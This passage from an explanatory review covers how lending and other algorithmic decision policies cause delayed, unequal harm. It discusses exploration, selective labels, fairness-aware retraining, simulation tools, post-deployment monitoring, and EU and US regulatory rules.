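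Lee and colleagues describe one design from this work that randomises only some decisions. The lender accepts everyone its current model expects to be worth accepting and holds a lottery among the rest, so nobody is randomly refused a loan they would otherwise have received.

The experiment still harms some borrowers. At a true repayment rate of 75%, about 50 of the 200 randomly chosen borrowers default, and each loses 150 points under the usual assumption. The average borrower still gains about 19 points, but people with a 0.4 chance of repaying would lose 60 points on average if the bank also experimented on them. The bank covers its own losses, but the borrowers who default lose points to provide information that mostly helps later applicants.

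Random policies can also give two people with the same features different decisions, which Lee and colleagues warn could violate European non-discrimination law. They add that whether people see a lottery as fair depends partly on how familiar it is. The benefits of randomness can take a long time to appear. In one comparison by Kilbertus and colleagues, random policies overtook the fixed one only at step 50, which would be more than twelve years for a lender that updates its model every quarter.

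### Uncertainty that falls unevenly

Lee and colleagues argue that a lender shouldn't penalize an applicant for what the lender doesn't know, especially when past exclusion caused the gap in knowledge. They identify six sources of uncertainty: which inequalities to correct, how well the data represent the population, what the features measure, whether the model is the best one, how precise each prediction is, and what would have happened to rejected people. The last two reinforce each other. When a group has few past borrowers, predictions about its members are imprecise, so a cautious lender rejects them, doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, and continues to make imprecise predictions.

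One remedy is to accept applicants if the top of the uncertainty range around their predicted chance of repaying is above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 80% and two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, each have a predicted chance of 76%. The prediction for the applicant from A is based on 100 similar borrowers, so the range is about 8 points either way. Its top is 84%, and the lender accepts. The prediction for the applicant from B is based on 900 borrowers, so the range is about 3 points either way. Its top is 79%, and the lender refuses. The advantage disappears as the lender gathers data on people like the applicant from A. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the rule uses uncertainty, not group membership, though a refused applicant from B with the same prediction may not find this distinction convincing.

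Their simulation gives little support for random exploration itself. Over ten quarters of artificial loan applications, three forms of exploration performed much like a policy with no exploration. The method that stood out trained the model on estimated results for rejected applicants as well as actual results for accepted ones. It reduced the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit when the data contained moderate historical and measurement bias, but earned somewhat less when there was no bias.

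However, the training formula that Lee and colleagues publish adds the expected profit on rejected applicants to the model's score, as if the lender had earned it. The model can therefore improve its score just by predicting that more rejected people would repay. That would increase lending to anyone the data underrate, so it might explain part of the result.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

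Earlier methods for learning long-term policies mostly assume that the decision-maker sees everyone's outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows the problem with measuring fairness only among accepted people. A lender that measures equal opportunity this way will always find a gap of zero between groups, even if its policy is unfair, because every qualified person in the sample was accepted.

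A lender can instead predict the missing outcomes, but this can also hide a gap. If r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average error in the predictions for its rejected members, the measured gap in qualification is

measured gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A).

Suppose 70% of group B and 60% of group A are qualified, and the lender rejects 20% of B and 60% of A. If it overestimates rejected people's chances of being qualified by 10 points in both groups, it will think that 72% of B and 66% of A are qualified. It will then estimate the gap as 6 points instead of 10, because the error applies to a larger share of A.

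To keep the true gap below a limit ω, it is enough to keep the measured gap below ω/2 and the possible distortion from prediction errors below ω/2 as well. Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into a learning algorithm, SELLF:

1. Train a predictor on accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble people the policy usually rejects.
2. Use it to fill in the missing outcomes and measure the gap.
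3. Adjust the policy to increase reward, with a penalty whenever the measured gap exceeds ω/2.
4. Add another penalty when the people being rejected differ too much from those accepted in the past, because predictions about them are then unreliable.

The fourth step makes the policy accept a wider range of people. In the lending simulation, the measured gap differed noticeably from the true one when the penalty was too small. Too large a penalty made the policy accept too many people, and the true gap was worse than at any other setting tried.

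They compared SELLF with several methods in simulations based on credit scores, US court records and a Brazilian school exam. Each simulated decision-maker started with funds of 1,000, and ω was 0.05. The table shows the true gap and then the funds. The method of Yu and colleagues appears twice, once with outcomes for accepted people only and once with outcomes for everyone.

| Method | Lending (equal opportunity) | Bail (equal accuracy) | School programme (equal qualification) |
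|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38; 1,625 | 0.09; 999 | 0.15; 1,220 |
| Yu and colleagues, accepted people only | 0.37; 1,627 | 0.06; 839 | 0.14; 1,203 |
| Yu and colleagues, everyone's outcomes | 0.05; 1,157 | 0.08; 920 | 0.12; 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03; 1,246 | 0.05; 991 | 0.12; 1,132 |
| SELLF, with some certain rejections | 0.05; 1,326 | 0.02; 956 | 0.14; 1,158 |

In lending, Yu and colleagues' method barely changed the gap without the missing outcomes. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but fairness reduced the gain in funds by about 60%, from 625 to 246. No method met the limit in the school simulation, where students' starting points and how their chances changed over time mattered more than the decisions.

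SELLF's guarantee requires that everyone who might be rejected had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The version in the last row breaks this rule by rejecting anyone whose chance of acceptance under the policy is below 25%, yet it still did well in two of the three simulations. This is encouraging because few lenders would give every applicant a chance. But each policy took 500,000 simulated steps to train, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning on live applicants may be infeasible when the stakes are high. They leave a version that learns from past records to future work.

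### Retraining with a fairness-aware loss

Many organisations have no long-term plan and retrain their model on whoever is currently in the data. This can produce a stable model that serves one group badly. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairness term that a developer could add at each retraining without preventing the model from becoming stable.

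Penalizing the variance of the groups' losses, an obvious choice, can make the training objective non-convex, meaning that it may have several low points. The usual proof that retraining settles then fails.

Jin and colleagues also argue that distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the worst-case training from the earlier discussion of departures, can oscillate forever. In their example, one group wants a setting of +1 and the other wants −1, and each grows when the setting moves towards it. The setting jumps between 0.2 and −0.2, but only if the service takes the shortcut of fixing the groups' weights before it chooses the setting. Solving the worst-case problem properly gives a setting of 0 and stops the feedback, as in the earlier example, so the oscillation doesn't show that DRO itself fails.

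They propose three alternatives:

- Add a penalty equal to ρ times the average of the groups' squared losses, weighted by group size.
- Add ρ times the average of each person's squared loss, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group.
- Multiply each group's weight by 1 + ρ times its loss in the previous round.

In the earlier speech example, a tenth of users had a 30% error rate and the rest had 5%. With ρ = 5, the reweighting rule would raise the smaller group's weight in training from 10% to 18%.

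Retraining with any of these terms converges to a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. A larger ρ puts more weight on fairness but requires that response to be weaker. For the group penalty, Jin and colleagues proved that a larger ρ never widens the final gap in loss between two groups if people leave because of poor service and the larger group always gets better service.

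The gains varied a lot by dataset and method. On artificial data split 30% to 70% between two groups, all three methods narrowed the gap over 30 rounds. On a set of credit records with simulated responses, the group penalty and the reweighting rule barely changed a gap of about 0.047. The penalty on individual losses reduced it to roughly 0.03, but average loss rose from about 0.625 to 0.65.

### What each method requires

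| Method | Knowledge needed | Exploration on real people | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rateike and colleagues | How people respond to decisions, estimated from past records | None, if the records are representative | The population reaches the target from any start, if the target is possible and the estimates are right |
| Yin and colleagues (L-UCBFair) | Features that make the dynamics linear, and everyone's outcomes | Throughout learning | Total regret and unfairness grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes |
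| Weber and colleagues (ELF) | Past decisions, how likely each was, and people's later results | None now, but the old policy must have varied its decisions | At most a δ chance of returning a model that misses the target |
| Valdrighi and colleagues (SELLF) | Outcomes of accepted people | Throughout learning, across all kinds of applicants | The true gap stays below the limit with high probability, if both half-limits hold |
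| Jin and colleagues | Current losses, by group for two of the three versions | None | Retraining settles if people respond weakly enough |

A lender could combine several of these methods. It might accept a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off, track them and the applicants it refused for two years, and use the records to estimate how scores respond. It could then choose a policy for its steady state, as Rateike and colleagues do, and run ELF's test on that policy using records it had set aside. The test would catch a policy whose two-year effects were worse than estimated, but it couldn't confirm the steady state. A recession during those two years could also make the records unreliable for predicting how the next applicants would fare.

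## How can an institution detect delayed harm before and after deployment?

Two years of records can't show what state a population will eventually settle into, so a lender that wants to predict this has to run simulations. The lender rarely knows how people will respond to its decisions, but it can test which assumptions most affect the results.

### Running many versions of the environment

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool for this. It works in four steps:

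1. The developer lists the choices the institution controls, such as the lending policy, and the features of the environment it doesn't control, such as how many points a default costs. Each gets a range of values.
2. The tool simulates many rounds for each combination of values. Because people's responses are partly random, it repeats each simulation until the average result is stable.
3. It scores each run, for example by the largest rise in unfairness above the starting level.
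4. It fits a regression to find how much of the variation in those scores each choice or assumption explains, alone or in a pair.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones can cover every pair of settings. In a lending case, running 33 of the 768 combinations took six minutes instead of the 2.3 hours needed for all of them, and gave a similar ranking of what mattered.

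In the one-step lending example with group A at 10% of the population, demographic parity led to 49 repayments and 26 defaults for every 100 people in A. The group's average score therefore changes by 0.49 times the gain from repaying minus 0.26 times the penalty for defaulting. If the lender is unsure of the gain and the penalty, it can do a small version of the analysis in a table by trying two values of each.

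| | Default costs 100 points | Default costs 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment adds 25 points | −13.75 | −39.75 |
| Repayment adds 125 points | +35.25 | +9.25 |

Changing the gain moves the result by 49 points, and changing the penalty moves it by 26. The gain accounts for 49² / (49² + 26²) = 78% of the variation, so the lender should measure the gain first.

She and colleagues applied the tool to three cases.

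| Case | What explained most of the variation in unfairness | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Whether the bank maximised profit or enforced equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | Which of two types of prediction model the system used | 97% |
| Predictive policing | How much crime police discover outside the predicted hot spots | 69% |

In the opioid case, doctors prescribe less to patients whom a model rates as likely to become addicted. Patients who get too little pain relief may visit more doctors, which raises their risk scores further. The average gap between men's and women's scores grew from about 0.3% to 2.9%. No assumption about patients' behaviour explained even 1% of the variation, so a developer would do better to change the model than to study patients more closely. In the policing case, unfairness fell when police discovered more crime outside the hot spots,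 which suggests sending some patrols there.

The lending result, in which profit maximisation came out fairer than equal opportunity, needs more care because the score counted only increases in the gap between acceptance rates. A bank whose gap stays at 30 points scores 0, so it counts as fairer than a bank whose gap grows from 5 to 10 points, which scores 5.

The shares also depend on the ranges the developer chooses. If the lender in the small example had tried gains of only 70 and 80 points, the gain's share would have dropped from 78% to 3%. She and colleagues tried gains of 8 to 20 points and penalties of 16 to 40, far below the gain of 75 and penalty of 150 that Liu and colleagues assumed. Score changes explained little of the unfairness in She and colleagues' lending case, but larger changes might explain more.

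### Harms the builder left out

She and colleagues found that their lending and policing results agreed with the earlier work of Liu and colleagues and of Ensign and colleagues. But they had also used those studies to build their models of how people and crime records respond, so the agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers or patrols. They didn't test the simulations against the real world, and they note that trying every configuration on real people would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable.

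*Simulating Eutopia* models lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on census records. In the simulation, approvals encourage a group to apply again, and richer groups apply more often. When the bank enforced equal opportunity, it soon met the criterion, but men ended up filing four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. When the bank instead penalised the difference in average wealth between men and women, that difference fell from about 1,087 to 47, and the bank kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

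A simulation can show only the harms its builder included. In *Simulating Eutopia*, profit maximisation left slightly more inequality than equal opportunity did, whereas She and colleagues found profit maximisation much better. The two studies measured different things, but they also treat default differently. In *Simulating Eutopia*, borrowers who default are no poorer than before, so lending too much can't hurt anyone directly, and the harm comes from missing out on loans. In the lending case of She and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's score.

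A lender can reduce this problem by simulating policies under different assumptions about how people respond to rejection, such as that it discourages them or that it spurs them to improve, and preferring a policy that does acceptably under both. It can also record short-term predictions before launch and compare them with the results. If the simulation predicts that borrowers will gain 11 points in a year and they gain 2, the lender should also distrust its 20-year forecast. She and colleagues suggest updating the model with data collected after deployment.

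### What to record after launch

Most monitoring covers current users, whose results can improve simply because badly served people leave. An institution can avoid this distortion by following entry cohorts, meaning everyone who first applied in the same period, whether or not they came back.

Suppose 100 people from group A first apply in 2024, half with a score of 700 and half with 600. By 2026, 40 of the higher scorers and 10 of the lower scorers have returned, with the same scores as before. Among those who did not return, the 10 higher scorers are still at 700, but the 40 lower scorers have dropped to 560 on average. The average among returning applicants is 680, which looks like a gain of 30 points from the original 650. The average for the whole cohort is 634, a loss of 16. To detect that loss, the lender needs later scores for the people who left, from a credit bureau or a follow-up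 survey.

The institution should also record how many people return, by group and by whether it accepted them. A low rate isn't always a bad sign, since a borrower who has repaid may not need another loan, so the change after a new policy is more informative than the level. With small groups, the institution may need to collect data for longer before it can tell whether a difference is real. If 30% of rejected applicants return in group A and 40% in group B, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points with 400 people in each group, but 19 points with 50. Return rates also miss people who never applied, like the qualified students who stopped applying to the University of California. To find them, the institution needs outside data on who was eligible.

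A lender should keep separate records for people close to the cut-off, because those just above and just below it are nearly alike except for the decision. If scores rise by 6 points in the following year for those just above and fall by 5 for those just below, getting a loan rather than being refused improves scores near the cut-off by about 11 points. Bleemer used the same kind of comparison at Berkeley. The comparison fails if applicants can nudge their scores over the cut-off, and it doesn't show how a loan would affect people far below it. To measure that, the lender would need to accept some applicants at random.

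Finally, the lender should record score changes separately after repayment, default and rejection. These measured changes can replace the ones assumed in the one-step model. If the lender also stores each applicant's chance of acceptance under the policy used at the time, it can later use the records for off-policy evaluation.

### When a fairness measure fails because the model works

A model can meet a fairness criterion in training and fail it in use, even if the same people keep applying and nobody's circumstances change beforehand. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) explains that many criteria depend on observed outcomes, and institutions usually introduce a model to change those outcomes.

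In their example, a model predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance without a loan. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance to 81%. Before lenders use the model, they approve 30% of low-income applicants, so 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81% = 45% of low-income applicants become homeowners. The model predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, and it is right 55% of the time for both men and women. Its predictions for high-income applicants are also equally accurate for men and women, so it satisfies sufficiency.

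Now suppose that lenders use the predictions to find people in the poorer group who might otherwise miss out, and approve 80% of them. In that group, 71% of low-income applicants become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is right only 29% of the time, while it is still right 55% of the time in the other group. The model now fails the criterion because the extra loans helped people buy homes, so a failed criterion isn't proof of harm.

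Mishler and Dalmasso also tried a model based on a random number unrelated to the applicants. It satisfied equalized odds in training because it was equally useless for both groups. When lenders approved more people in one group who had high numbers, more of those people became homeowners. The model became more accurate for that group, and the two groups' error rates diverged.

Demographic parity still holds in this setting because it doesn't depend on outcomes. For the other criteria, Mishler and Dalmasso recommend using the outcome each person would have under one fixed decision, such as whether they would become a homeowner without a loan, because a change in lending doesn't affect that outcome. The earlier lending examples already define equal opportunity this way, using whether people would repay if they got a loan. Someone still has to estimate these outcomes for people who received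 a different decision. The criteria are also guaranteed to keep holding only if the population stays the same, so a lender whose decisions change later scores or applications must recalculate the measure for each new cohort.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

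Article 15 doesn't yet apply to lenders, employers or colleges. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 15. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so its original start date may still apply. But it requires providers to monitor compliance with Chapter III, so it can have little effect on these systems until the delayed duties apply.

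Article 15 fits feedback loops in the data well, such as when police patrols generate the crime records used for the next forecast. It doesn't cover a scoring formula that never learns, even if the resulting loans lower one group's scores for years. It is less clear whether a model that a bank retrains once a year "continues to learn". Article 72 could support the monitoring described above, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to follow rejected applicants or count people who stopped applying. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so recording results by group may become easier.

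### American limits on separate cut-offs

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, which it amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A statistical scoring system may use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. A lender therefore can't ordinarily use a cut-off of 600 for one race and 700 for another, even if doing so would have long-run benefits. This rules out many of the policies researchers have tested on the 2003 credit scores.

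Lenders used to be able to get around this with special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. They could require participants to have a characteristic in common, such as race or sex. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still design programmes for people with little credit experience, which might reach some of the applicants who lack a score.

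The CFPB also removed the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it had an unjustified, disproportionate effect on a protected group (disparate impact). An April 2025 executive order required agencies to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and issued the final rule in April 2026. It argued that the Act's wording doesn't refer to effects, and that fear of liability might lead lenders to take race or sex into account. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, and many critics argued that the test matters more as lenders adopt AI.

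The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), fair-housing groups and two compliance firms have sued to overturn it but didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. Home loans are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

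A neutral rule can still be unlawful if a lender uses it as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage people by race or sex. A lender that chose its scoring features to raise one group's acceptance rate might therefore also be at risk. Lowering the cut-off for all applicants because the loans should benefit both the bank and its borrowers looks much safer.

None of these credit rules requires a lender to find out how its decisions affect people later. The closest requirement is that lenders revalidate scoring systems that use age, for example by checking default rates in each score band or comparing recent applicants with the original population. Revalidation is meant to keep predictions accurate, so a system could pass even if its loans lowered one group's scores. The ban on discouraging applicants covers statements, but not repeated rejections that lead people to stop applying. The CFPB's *12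 CFR Part 1002* notes that a separate May 2026 rule dropped the requirement to report prices and reasons for denial, so public data on small-business lending will also be less detailed.

A lender can still monitor delayed effects voluntarily. Regulation B allows it to use otherwise barred information, such as race, to test its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It is doubtful that a two-year study of applicants' scores would count as such a test, because an unintended effect no longer violates the regulation.
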